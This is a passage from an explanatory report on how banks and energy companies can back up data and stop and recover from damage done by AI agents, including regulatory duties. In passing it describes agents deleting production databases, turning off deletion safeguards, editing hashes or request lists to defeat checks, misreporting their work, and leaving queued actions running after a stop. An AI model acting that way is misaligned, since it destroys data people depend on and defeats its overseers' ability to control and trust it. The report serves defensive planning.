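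CSBS's *Data Backup Programs*, written for bank directors by the US association of state bank supervisors, recommends separate logins for the backup systems. The encryption key also has to be out of the agent's reach. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests writing a master key on paper and keeping it in a safe. An attacker could lock a company out of intact backups by deleting all its accounts, so the NCSC advises agreeing on another way to regain access, such as a passphrase that staff store on paper and give to the provider by phone.

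### Delayed deletion and deletion protection

With *delayed deletion*, also called soft deletion, the system hides the data but keeps it for a fixed period in case someone wants it back. Before the PocketOS case, Railway did this only for deletions made through its website. *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns a customer's volume that a direct request deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

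Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. Abdelwahab says Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups. If both changes had been in place that Friday, Crane could probably have reversed the deletion without Railway's help.

The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 pm on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 6 pm on Sunday, 15 hours before staff return at 9 am on Monday. The NCSC recommends matching the delay to how often staff check and sending an alert by a route that would still work if an attacker controlled the company's systems.

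Delaying the deletion of a volume also does not protect data deleted inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after removing a whole group of tables. The volume still existed, so the new safeguard did not apply. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups or turned them on.

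*Deletion protection* is a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. It would stop an agent that sends a single mistaken command, but an agent that tries to get around the block may turn the setting off and try again, if its login allows that. Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, has the same weakness. Microsoft warns that an attacker using an account with enough rights can disable it before deleting the backups. The agent therefore must not have permission to change either safeguard, and an independent copy is still needed.

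### UniSuper's deleted cloud environment

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, invested over A$135 billion for more than 647,000 members in 2024. In May that year, Google's cloud service deleted the private environment that ran many of the fund's systems. Members could not use its online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

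A setup mistake, not AI, caused the deletion. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces it to early 2023, when Google's staff set up UniSuper's environment with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a default term of one year and deleted the environment when the term ended. Google normally warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no warning.

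In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion had removed both copies. It also said that backups with "an additional service provider" had minimised data loss and greatly helped the restoration.

In its own account, published on 24 May, Google says the deleted environment covered two zones in one region. It credits the recovery to backups in its own storage service and to backup software from another company. The two accounts can both be true, since UniSuper may have used several sets of backups. In both, the duplicates failed and backups outside the deleted environment survived, but the accounts do not establish that the fund would have lost its data without the second provider.

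UniSuper's duplicates could have passed the independence test for any agent the fund used and still been lost, because the deletion came from Google's side. A bank should therefore also check whether one mistake by its cloud provider could delete both the data and the copy. UniSuper's backups in a separate service at the same provider survived, but such backups might not survive the closure of the whole account. Keeping a copy with a second provider protects against that, but it adds another storage bill and another set of logins to secure.

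### Sheltered Harbor

US banks have a shared standard for a backup copy of last resort, from Sheltered Harbor, a not-for-profit subsidiary of FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing information about cyber threats. Sheltered Harbor grew out of exercises that the industry and the government held in 2015. Its president, Recalde, writes in *The Best Defense is a Plan C* that many institutions run their main system and its backup as live duplicates, so corruption in one can spread to the other. If both fail, perhaps nobody will know who owns which account or how much is in it.

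ICBA, which represents community banks, describes the voluntary standard's three parts in *Sheltered Harbor*. Every night, a bank saves its customers' account data in a common format. The data goes into an encrypted vault that nobody can change and that is separate from all the bank's other systems and backups. The bank also writes and tests a plan for serving customers from that data. Independent auditors check the arrangements every year.

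The vault can be simple. FIS (2019), which supplies banking software, offered to extract a bank's deposit account data at the end of each day, encrypt it onto a tape and lock the tape in an offline vault. An agent cannot delete the tape because it cannot reach it. But if the ledger fails at 5 pm, before that day's tape is made, the latest tape does not include that day's payments.

Sheltered Harbor is meant to let customers see their balances and withdraw some money while the bank repairs its main systems. FS-ISAC's *How to Survive a Severe Cyber Outage* (2024) says this should be possible within 24 to 36 hours. That is far too slow for card payments, but much better than keeping the bank closed until staff rebuild the ledger.

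ASIFMA, a trade association for financial firms in Asia, makes the sharpest criticism in *Data Vaulting* (2022). It calls using the vault to let one bank serve another's customers "untested". The rescuing bank would still have to identify the customers and find the staff to serve them, so ASIFMA expects the method to work mainly for small banks. ASIFMA also objects that the vault holds only a snapshot of balances. From a balance of £1,240, a bank can see what it owes a customer, but not whether last week's disputed card payment went through.

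ASIFMA's members would have to pay for any vault that regulators required, so they had a reason to stress the drawbacks. ICBA says banks vault other vital data besides account data, which may answer part of the objection about balances. But ASIFMA is right that restoring from a vault is slow and that vaults miss recent transactions. A bank that can afford both should keep a vault and an online immutable backup, and restore from the backup first.

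### Offline copies for energy companies

Offline copies work better for controllers than for ledgers. A ledger changes every second, while a turbine's control program may stay the same for months, so an old copy of it can still be complete. The energy company has to make a new copy after every approved change, or a restore will bring back old settings.

NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026), from the US standards institute, lists what a company needs to rebuild its OT systems. The list goes well beyond the control programs:

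- **Settings and firmware** for controllers, network switches and firewalls, along with the graphics for operators' screens.
- **Tools for loading them**, including the manufacturer's software, licence keys and special cables. A control program is useless if the only laptop that can install it has also lost its software.
- **Network and wiring diagrams**, both printed and electronic, and lists of which sensor or motor connects to which controller.
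- **Spare parts** that work with the saved programs.

The attack on the smaller Polish heating plant shows why parts matter as well as programs, since no backup could fix its worst-damaged controller.

Some of these copies should be kept on site. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, a planning programme for critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA assumes an emergency in which companies cannot trust their internet connections or suppliers and attackers are already inside the OT network. In that emergency, operators could be unable to reach a cloud backup even if it were intact. According to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026), CISA also tells operators to document their systems,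 back up critical files and practise replacing equipment or switching to manual systems.

Staff also need to know that a saved program is the right one. NIST suggests storing a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An agent that can edit both the file and the hash can defeat this check, so the hashes belong on paper or on a disc that nobody can rewrite. An engineer also has to compare the program with an approved version, because matching hashes don't rule out that it was already wrong when someone saved it.

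### When every backup contains the error

Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers backs up its records every night and keeps each backup for 14 days. An agent handles requests to change phone numbers. Each day from the morning of day 0, it also overwrites 100 numbers that nobody asked to change. On the morning of day 20, staff investigate a complaint about missing login codes and find 2,000 wrong numbers.

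The oldest remaining backup is from the night of day 6. By then the agent had overwritten 700 phone numbers, so those are wrong in every copy. The bank can recover the other 1,300 from that backup, but it has to ask 700 customers for their numbers by some means other than phone.

Suppose the bank also makes an immutable copy once a month and keeps each one for a year. The last copy before the fault was made ten days before day 0 and contains the original numbers. If 1% of customers change their number each month, about three of the 700 did so after that copy was made and before the agent overwrote their record. The copy is out of date for those three, so the bank has to contact them instead of all 700.

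Staff can compare the monthly copy with the current records, which gives about 3,000 differences, and use customers' requests to separate genuine changes from errors. They should not restore the whole copy, because that would also undo about 1,000 changes that customers have requested since it was made. A change log reaching back to the monthly copy would recover the last three numbers too, but a log kept for only 14 days would not.

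A *reconciliation check* compares records with an independent source. A program could compare each day's phone number changes with the changes customers requested. On day 0 it would find about 133 changes and 33 requests. The agent must not be able to edit the list of requests, or it could make the requests match the changes.

| What the bank has | When staff find the fault | Wrong numbers | Wrong in every copy |
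|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backups for 14 days | Day 20 | 2,000 | 700 |
| The same, plus monthly immutable copies | Day 20 | 2,000 | None, but about three are out of date |
| Nightly backups, plus a weekly check | Day 7 at the latest | Up to 700 | None |
| Nightly backups, plus a nightly check | Day 1 | 100 | None |

The checks help more than the monthly copies because they stop the damage as well as making it recoverable. But a check catches only the kind of error it was designed to detect. If the agent had swapped the numbers of customers who had asked for a change, the totals would still have matched. The monthly copies protect against errors that nobody thought to check for.

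In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes a similar real case, in which a Railway customer repeatedly tried to restore a database. Railway found that the data had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was of an empty database. Its engineers rebuilt the records from the remains of the deleted data, but customers can't count on that kind of recovery.

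If a bank keeps only its last 14 backups, an agent can erase every good copy by triggering 14 new ones in an hour. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number.

### How long to keep copies

AWS advises keeping copies for longer than a fault could realistically go unnoticed, but nobody knows in advance how long that is. The US bank regulators' joint council, quoted by CSBS, warns that data that looks sound can turn out much later to be wrong, and suggests keeping backups of critical files for longer.

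Keeping some older copies is fairly cheap. Fourteen nightly backups and twelve monthly ones make 26 full copies, less than twice as many as the nightly backups alone, while keeping every nightly backup for a year would mean 365. Many systems save only what has changed since the last copy, which reduces the difference in storage. However, a bank that locks its copies for a year cannot delete them early to save money, even if it set the period by mistake.

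Immutable backups are a harder problem when they contain personal data, because a company cannot delete one customer's data from them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some circumstances require a company to erase their data, and companies must not keep personal data for longer than they need it. Keeping old copies also increases the amount of data that thieves could steal.

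One way to handle a customer's erasure request when backups are locked is to erase the customer's data from the live system, keep a minimal list of erasures, and apply the list again after any restore. The data stays in the locked copies until they expire, so the bank needs legal advice on how long a delay is acceptable. The law also requires banks to keep some records for years, and customers generally cannot have those erased during that time.

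Another way is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This makes the customer's data unreadable in every copy at once, including the immutable ones. But an agent that can delete keys could destroy all 100,000 customers' records without touching a backup. The bank would need an independent copy of the keys, and would have to erase a customer's key from that copy too on request.

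The retention period should therefore depend on the data. An energy company can keep copies of controller programs for years, because they contain almost no personal information. A bank that runs a reliable nightly check on customers' phone numbers has less reason to keep a year of copies than one that waits for complaints.

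## Stopping an agent and restoring service

Good copies only help if staff notice the damage, stop the agent and restore the right data. They should work in this order:

1. **Detect** the damage from signals that do not come from the agent.
2. **Stop** the agent and everything it has started.
3. **Preserve evidence**, including a copy of the damaged system.
4. **Establish the damage** from system records.
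5. **Choose the restore point**, the moment to which staff will return the data.
6. **Restore** the data onto a separate, clean system.
7. **Reconcile** the restored data with other records.
8. **Reopen** the service in stages.

If staff restore data before stopping the agent, the agent can damage the restored data too. At the Polish heating plant, the attackers were still in the network while staff repaired its controllers. Restoring over the damaged database also destroys the evidence and every valid transaction made since the damage.

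### Signals that do not depend on the agent

A faulty agent may not know it has done damage, and a compromised one may hide it. Staff therefore need signals from the systems the agent changes:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows in each important table | A mass deletion | Wrong values in rows that still exist |
| Deletions and edits per minute by each account | An agent making far more changes than usual | Slow damage |
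| Failed reconciliation with another organisation's records | Missing or altered payments | Errors in records that nobody else holds |
| New accounts and changed permissions | An agent or attacker gaining more access | Misuse of existing access |
| Equipment readings that differ from the day's plan | A wrong command | A wrong setting that has not yet taken effect |

The program that collects these signals needs its own login, and the agent must not be able to edit what the program collects. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. It also recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

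False alarms limit how sensitive a check can be. If a program checks the deletion rate every minute and 0.1% of its checks raise a false alarm, staff will get about 1.4 false alarms a day, or more than 500 a year. If the bank has one real incident a year, staff will probably have stopped taking the alarm seriously by the time it happens.

A bank can reduce this problem by starting with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as automatically suspending the agent's write access for ten minutes while someone investigates. Stopping the whole payment service should require stronger evidence, such as a high deletion rate together with a failed reconciliation.

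### Why ending the process is not enough

Ending an agent's process stops the program that runs the model, but work the agent has already handed to other systems can continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes several ways this happens. The agent may have queued a job, scheduled a task, or passed a credential to a *sub-agent*, another agent it started to do part of the work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see sub-agents.

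Suppose a bank's agent queues a deletion for 03:00. At 02:45, staff cancel the agent's task, end its process and revoke its login. All three actions succeed, but the program that handles the queue has its own login and deletes the records at 03:00.

The stop button in the agent's software may also fail to stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that in all six, some actions could still take effect after the software had reported the run cancelled.

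Staff therefore need to block the agent's work at its destination as well as at its source:

1. **Refuse the agent's changes** at the database, payment system or equipment gateway. Staff should also close connections that are already open, because disabling an account does not always end them.
2. **Revoke its credentials**, including any it passed on and any others it found.
3. **Hold its queued jobs and scheduled tasks** without deleting them, since they are evidence.
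4. **End its process** and those of its sub-agents.
5. **Watch the destination systems' logs** for further attempts.

Zhu and Wang's tests support blocking at the destination. An action that the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one that withdrew the task's authority centrally but did not block the destination. When they withdrew the authority and also blocked the destination, the destination refused the action, even after a restart. The tests were small and used no real outside providers, so they show that the method can work but not how well companies could apply it.

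If the program that handles the queue also processes customers' payments, switching it off stops those payments too. Zhu and Wang's method would let the program refuse only work that depends on the stopped agent and continue with work that someone else has independently authorised. A bank can do this only if the queue records who authorised each job.

Staff may also be unable to tell whether an outside supplier has stopped its part of the work. Zhu and Wang classify such cases as "indeterminate", and their method never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. A bank should do the same and keep blocking changes from that supplier until it has an answer.

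*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. It also warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it. An attacker who can send one could halt a bank's fraud checks without touching its data, so the stop control needs its own login. That login has to work at any hour, even if the main login system is down.

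### When an abrupt stop does harm

An abrupt stop is usually right if the agent is destroying data. If a database is partway through one long deletion, interrupting it before the change becomes permanent normally restores every row. But some tasks are more dangerous half finished than finished:

| What the agent is doing | What an abrupt stop can cause | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a database stores customers' names | Some records are in the new format and some in the old | Cancel the whole change, or finish the current stage |
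| Sending a batch of payments | Nobody knows which payments have left | Hold the rest, then ask the receiving system what arrived |
| Starting a turbine | The turbine may stay at a speed at which it vibrates | Let the turbine's own controller finish the start or shut it down in sequence |
| Charging 50,000 home batteries | The batteries keep following their last instruction | Tell every battery to return to its stored plan |

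The effect of stopping an agent partway through a *migration*, which moves data to a new structure or system, depends on the database. MySQL removes a table permanently even inside a transaction, and Kaya and colleagues found the same on MariaDB. On PostgreSQL and SQLite, cancelling the transaction brought the table back. An agent can often run a whole migration in one transaction on PostgreSQL, so an abrupt stop returns the database to its original state. On MySQL, the same stop can leave the old table deleted and the new one incomplete.

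Companies should decide in advance how to stop each agent and what safe state its systems should enter. In a *safe state*, a system can wait without causing further harm. For a bank, this usually means blocking new changes to the affected records and holding outgoing payments. Customers may still be able to make small card payments under a fixed limit, as RBS group customers did in 2012.

Switching everything off at an energy company is often unsafe because homes lose heat and hospitals lose power. The safe state may be one where equipment keeps running under its ordinary automation while people take over the agent's decisions. If pressure is rising in a boiler, the safe state may be a shutdown. CISA notes that each sector has its own safe states.

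### Keeping the evidence and measuring the damage

Once the agent has stopped, staff should copy the damaged database, the change log, the agent's tool calls and its memory before they repair anything. At the Polish heating plant, resetting the controllers erased their logs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* guidance for the Australian government includes decommissioning an agent's memory and removing or repurposing its own logs and tools when it is shut down. Those steps are sensible when an agent is retired, but during an incident they could destroy evidence that staff have not yet copied.

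Staff should then work out the damage from system records, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. Kaya and colleagues did this by comparing each database before and after the agent's work, and never used the agent's account as evidence. They also deliberately damaged each database to confirm that the comparison detected the damage. A bank can run the same test before it has to rely on its own comparison.

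The comparison has to include accounts and settings as well as data. One of the scripted mistakes created an administrator account that survived recovery on MySQL and MariaDB, because the backup covered only the shop's own databases and the server kept its list of accounts elsewhere. On PostgreSQL, the tested method restored the whole server, which removed the extra account. An attacker could use a surviving account to return after staff believe the incident is over.

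A setting the agent changed can also undo the repair. In one trial on ClickHouse, the agent changed only a rule on how long to keep data, and the database then deleted older orders automatically. If staff restored the orders without changing the rule back, the database could delete them again.

Sometimes the damage is smaller than it looks. In another ClickHouse trial, the agent renamed the orders table and did not change it back. A program querying the old name would have failed to find the table, although every row was intact. Staff who went straight to the backup could spend an hour restoring data they could have recovered by renaming the table.

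### A deletion at 02:00

Suppose an agent deletes 30,000 payment records from a bank's database at 02:00. A reconciliation fails at 02:35, and staff stop the service at 02:40. The latest backup is from midnight, and a change log records every change since then.

The best restore point is just before 02:00, when the agent made its first harmful change. Over the next 40 minutes, customers and other banks made 200 valid transactions a second, or 480,000 in total. If staff simply returned the database to 02:00, they would lose all of these.

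| Step | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the midnight backup | 4 TB at 1 GB a second | 67 minutes |
| Replay the change log from midnight to 02:00 | Two hours of changes at five times normal speed | 24 minutes |
| Re-enter the valid transactions from 02:00 to 02:40 | 480,000 at 1,000 a second | 8 minutes |
| **Total before checks** | | **99 minutes** |

If staff start at 02:40, the data is ready at 04:19. A bank that must restore payments within two hours would have 21 minutes left for all the checks.

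Staff can save time by starting to copy the backup at 02:40, before they know exactly what the agent did. They don't need the restore point until the log replay begins at 03:47, which gives them 67 minutes to investigate. This works only if the midnight backup is sound. If the agent had also changed records at 23:00, staff would need an older backup or a separate repair for those records.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone:

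| Change | Total before checks |
|---|---|
| Re-entering transactions takes twice as long | 107 minutes |
| Staff stop the service after 80 minutes instead of 40 | 107 minutes |
| Replaying the log takes twice as long | 123 minutes |
| Copying the backup takes twice as long | 165 minutes |
| The backup is 24 hours old instead of two | 363 minutes |

Copying is the slowest step in the original estimate, so halving its speed lengthens recovery more than halving the speed of either other step. But the age of the backup can matter most. Every extra hour of log adds 12 minutes, and once the backup is more than about five and a half hours old, replaying the log takes longer than copying the backup. A bank that backs up once a day at midnight would recover from a deletion at 02:00 in 99 minutes, but would need about six hours if the deletion happened just before the next midnight.

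Backing up every four hours would limit the replay to 48 minutes, but copying the backup could still be slow. In October 2018, the code-hosting company GitHub had to repair inconsistent databases after an incident that did not involve AI. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) says the company made backups every four hours but kept them in remote cloud storage, and restoring several terabytes took hours.

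A bank can only find out how long its recovery would take by running a trial. AWS says that restoring a database in one of its services can take from 10 minutes to hours, depending on how many logged changes the service has to apply. AWS's *Amazon RDS* explains that the service applies the logs one after another, so adding machines may not make the replay faster. The service also makes the restored database available before all its data has arrived, so some requests are slow at first. Staff can avoid this by running a full read of every important table before giving customers access.

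### Replacing the database or repairing it

Re-entering 480,000 transactions takes only eight minutes in the example, but it is the step most likely to introduce new errors. The change log mixes valid transactions with the agent's changes, so a program has to separate them. The program must also update the records without sending the payments again. Some customers' requests will have failed between 02:00 and 02:40 because a record was missing. The log records only completed changes, so staff need to find the failed requests elsewhere.

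The alternative is to rebuild the 02:00 data on a separate system and copy only the 30,000 missing rows into the live database. Staff then don't need to re-enter anything, and services that don't use the missing rows can stay open. This is usually better after a simple deletion by a faulty agent.

Restoring only the deleted rows is a poor choice if staff don't trust the rest of the database. Besides deleting rows, an attacker who controlled the agent may have changed account numbers or added a login. Replacing the whole database takes longer to get right, but it also removes undetected changes if the attacker made them after the restore point and staff don't re-enter them.

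Firms should restore backups on a separate system. When financial firms restore backups on their own systems, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the source system. An agent or attacker that still has access to the old system therefore does not automatically have access to the new one.

### Reconciling the bank's records

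DORA also requires checks and reconciliations during recovery, including when a firm rebuilds data from outside parties. In the example, staff could start with three:

- **Counts.** If each of the 480,000 transactions makes two ledger entries, the restored ledger should have exactly 960,000 more entries than it had just before 02:00.
- **Totals.** All the entries should add up to zero, and payments to each other bank should match that bank's records or the payment network's.
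- **Samples.** Staff should follow a few hundred individual payments from the customer's request to the final balance, because counts and totals can match even if the bank has credited the wrong customers.

Suppose the program re-enters 479,940 transactions and rejects 60. Staff can reopen most services while they handle the 60 by hand, as long as they block changes to the accounts involved. If the program rejects 60,000, the restore point or the method is probably wrong, and reopening would spread the errors.

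GitHub accepted a longer outage because its stated strategy was to put the integrity of its data ahead of the website's usability and the speed of recovery. It planned to restore the backups, synchronise the copies at both sites and return to a stable arrangement before it resumed queued jobs. To protect its own data, a bank should also leave queued jobs until late in the recovery, since the agent may have queued one of them.

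### Returning a plant to remote control

An energy company has to keep its equipment safe while it repairs the computers that control that equipment, so it recovers in a different order from a bank. Its first task is often to put people at the controls.

**Manual operation.** Crews go to the most important sites and switch the equipment from remote to local control, so that a queued command can't move a breaker while someone is working on it. They phone in readings and write down every action with its time, because the control-room computers will not have recorded it. If each visit takes 45 minutes, including travel, 12 crews need almost four hours to cover 60 substations. The company should decide beforehand which sites come first, such as those that supply hospitals.

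The control room should get its measurements back before it can send commands, because an operator who can't see the equipment's state might restore power to a line that a crew is repairing. Staff should check the screens against the crews' readings before relying on the screens. If a screen shows a breaker as open but the crew can see that it is closed, the company should leave that site under local control until someone finds the cause.

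Before reconnecting a controller, engineers should compare its program, limits, firmware and user accounts with an approved copy. They should also check the relays and other protective devices, which an agent or attacker may have changed too. CISA recommends keeping a record of the known good state so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup.

To restore remote control, staff should clear any waiting commands, then reconnect one site at a time, testing each with a harmless operation before moving to the next. Crews should stay at the most important sites until remote control works.

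The company should reconnect the agent last, with read access only, once staff know what went wrong. Crews get tired and can't keep up manual operation for long, so there is pressure to reconnect quickly. But if staff reconnect before checking the settings, they may have to send the crews out again.

### What to tell customers

Customers need to know what they can and can't do. In its first message, a bank might tell them that transfers are unavailable, cards still work for payments under £200, and the next update will come at 04:00. It should also ask them not to repeat any payment they made between 02:00 and 02:40, because the original may have gone through.

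The bank should reconcile its records before promising that it has lost no data. A statement such as "we are checking payments made after 2 am" is less reassuring, but the bank won't have to withdraw it. An energy company's message should put safety first, for example by telling people who depend on medical equipment where to get help.

A deletion can also remove the means of contacting customers. In April 2022, a deletion that did not involve an AI agent cut off 775 customers of the software company Atlassian from their products. Atlassian reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for service to return. Atlassian (2022) explained that the deletion had removed key contact details, so it could not reach customers quickly. A bank should keep an up-to-date contact list outside the systems that its agents can change.

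DORA requires financial firms to have plans for telling clients about major incidents, and to assign at least one person to carry out the communication strategy. That person should not also run the repair. The bank may have to report to its regulators during the repair, and those reports need to match what it tells customers.

### Who may declare the system sound

A company should let many people stop an agent but only a few declare the system sound. If a junior operator stops an agent unnecessarily, the company usually loses some time, but if someone reopens a bank with wrong balances, every later transaction makes the errors harder to correct.

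DORA requires firms to assign roles for different kinds of incident, but its articles on recovery and incident management do not specify who declares a restored system sound. A bank could require two signatures. The person responsible for the ledger would confirm that the records reconcile, and the head of security would confirm that the agent and any attacker no longer have access. Neither should be the engineer who carried out the restore, because that person is likely to be tired and to want it to have worked.

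In an energy company, the person responsible for safe operation, usually the control-room supervisor on duty, should make the decision. CISA says humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety. IT staff can confirm that a server is running but not that operators can rely on it, as FirstEnergy's frozen alarms showed in 2003.

Each person who can declare a system sound needs a deputy, because an incident may happen while that person is asleep or on a plane. Both need the authority to refuse. If the chief executive can overrule them to meet a two-hour target, the company should record any such decision and the name of the person who made it.

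## Checking the safeguards against rules and by rehearsal

A company can check its safeguards by comparing them with the rules that apply to it and by trying them out. Comparing them with the rules is quicker, but most binding rules were not written with AI agents in mind and leave the details to the company. A bank can therefore comply with them and still not know whether it could restore payments in two hours.

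### The EU's DORA

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, says firms must "withstand, respond to and recover from" any disruption involving information technology. DORA has no separate rules for AI agents, but its duties apply whether a person, an agent or a failed disk caused the disruption.

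Article 12 requires a bank to document which data it backs up and how often. It also requires the bank to test backups and restoration "periodically", as reprinted in Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*. Article 11 requires all but the smallest firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. Giving an agent write access to the payment system is arguably such a change, so the bank should test again afterwards rather than wait for the annual test.

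A bank must restore backups on a system separate from the "source" system, but *DORA038*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, acknowledges that "source" has no definition. It could mean the production system or the storage that holds the backups. A bank that restores to a system separate from both satisfies either reading.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting a major incident. Suppose the 02:00 deletion in the earlier example happens on a Saturday. The bank becomes aware of it at 02:35 and classifies it as major at 05:00.

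| Report | Deadline | Latest time in the example | Some of what it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Four hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | 09:00 on Saturday | How the bank discovered the incident, and whether it has activated a continuity plan |
| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report | 09:00 on Tuesday | Affected processes, effects on clients and temporary measures |
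| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later | Root causes, when the bank fixed them, and costs |

Some firms can wait until noon on the next working day if a reporting deadline falls on a weekend, but banks can't delay the first two reports this way. The intermediate report is due even if nothing has changed. The final report will be hard to write if staff erased the records of the agent's tool calls during the repair.

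### British and Canadian rules

The UK's operational resilience rules, from the FCA and the PRA, start from services rather than computer systems. A bank must identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption. It must also map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA's guidance on testing lists the deletion, corruption or manipulation of critical data among the scenarios to consider.

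An impact tolerance is harder to meet than a database recovery time. Staff could restore the database in under two hours while customers still couldn't make payments because a queue or login system wasn't ready. The rules don't mention AI agents, but a bank that properly maps its payment service should find any agent that can change the service.

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, does address agents directly. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin published in July, suggests that banks:

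- give each agent its own identity, with only the access it needs and credentials that expire quickly
- require approval for high-impact actions
- test what happens when an AI system fails, and keep a manual fallback
- write and test plans for responding to AI incidents
- require suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI.

Institutions "can consider" these practices, so the bulletin itself does not oblige a bank to adopt any of them, but they show how OSFI connects agents to its existing guidelines on technology, resilience and suppliers. The bulletin does not mention backups, so a bank that used it as a checklist could miss the safeguard that mattered most at PocketOS. The bulletin also recommends using AI to speed up patching. After the outages of November 2026, a bank should follow that advice only if it can test patches at the faster pace.

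### What US bank regulators expect

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. A footnote in the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance".

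Including agents in SR 26-2 would not have addressed the biggest risks in this area. The guidance mostly concerns models that produce estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and how a bank should validate them. It does not cover permissions to delete records or how to restore deleted records.

According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are still subject to the general expectations for banks. Regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

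Pape (2026) reports in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that a bank must also tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. The 36 hours start when the bank determines that one has occurred. The rule covers serious disruption to operations as well as data theft, and it does not require an attacker, so a deletion by a faulty agent could count.

Examiners have begun asking about agents. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ask about kill switches in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI. State agencies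 supervise about 79% of US banks.

The most relevant US document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The framework bases controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents.

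According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider, among other factors, whether an action is reversible. For the most consequential agents, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent and recover. The framework also covers outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as those customers connect to their accounts.

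The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but a bank still learns something useful if it finds it can't answer an examiner's question about suspending an agent. The OCC also said in April that regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, so firmer guidance may follow.

### Standards for the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security standards that are mandatory for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The standards generally do not cover local distribution networks or fuel pipelines. The strictest requirements apply to the control centres and equipment whose loss would do the most harm.

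The versions in force at the start of 2026 do not mention AI agents. They would still apply to many things an agent might do:

| Subject | What the standards require | How an agent could fall through |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies authorise people's access according to need, check the authorisations every quarter, and review privileges at least every 15 months | Several rules refer to individuals, and the definition of interactive remote access covers a person's connection, not one between two programs |
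| Configuration changes | Companies record an approved baseline, authorise changes to it and, for the most important systems, test changes first and look for unauthorised ones every 35 days | The baseline covers items such as firmware, software and patches, so a changed temperature limit may not count |
| Recovery plans | Companies test the plan at least every 15 months | A discussion around a table can count as a test |

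A person who connects remotely to a protected system must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. Because of the gap in the access rules, an agent that connects as software may not face the same requirement, although the company must still restrict which connections it allows. A cautious company would apply the stricter rule to both people and agents.

The most important control centres must also carry out a practical recovery exercise at least every 36 months, in an environment resembling production. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but not that the backup is unreadable or the controller's cable is missing. Three years is a long gap between exercises when suppliers update the software every few months.

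The guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA published in 2025 fills some of these gaps, but it is voluntary.

### Low-risk tasks only?

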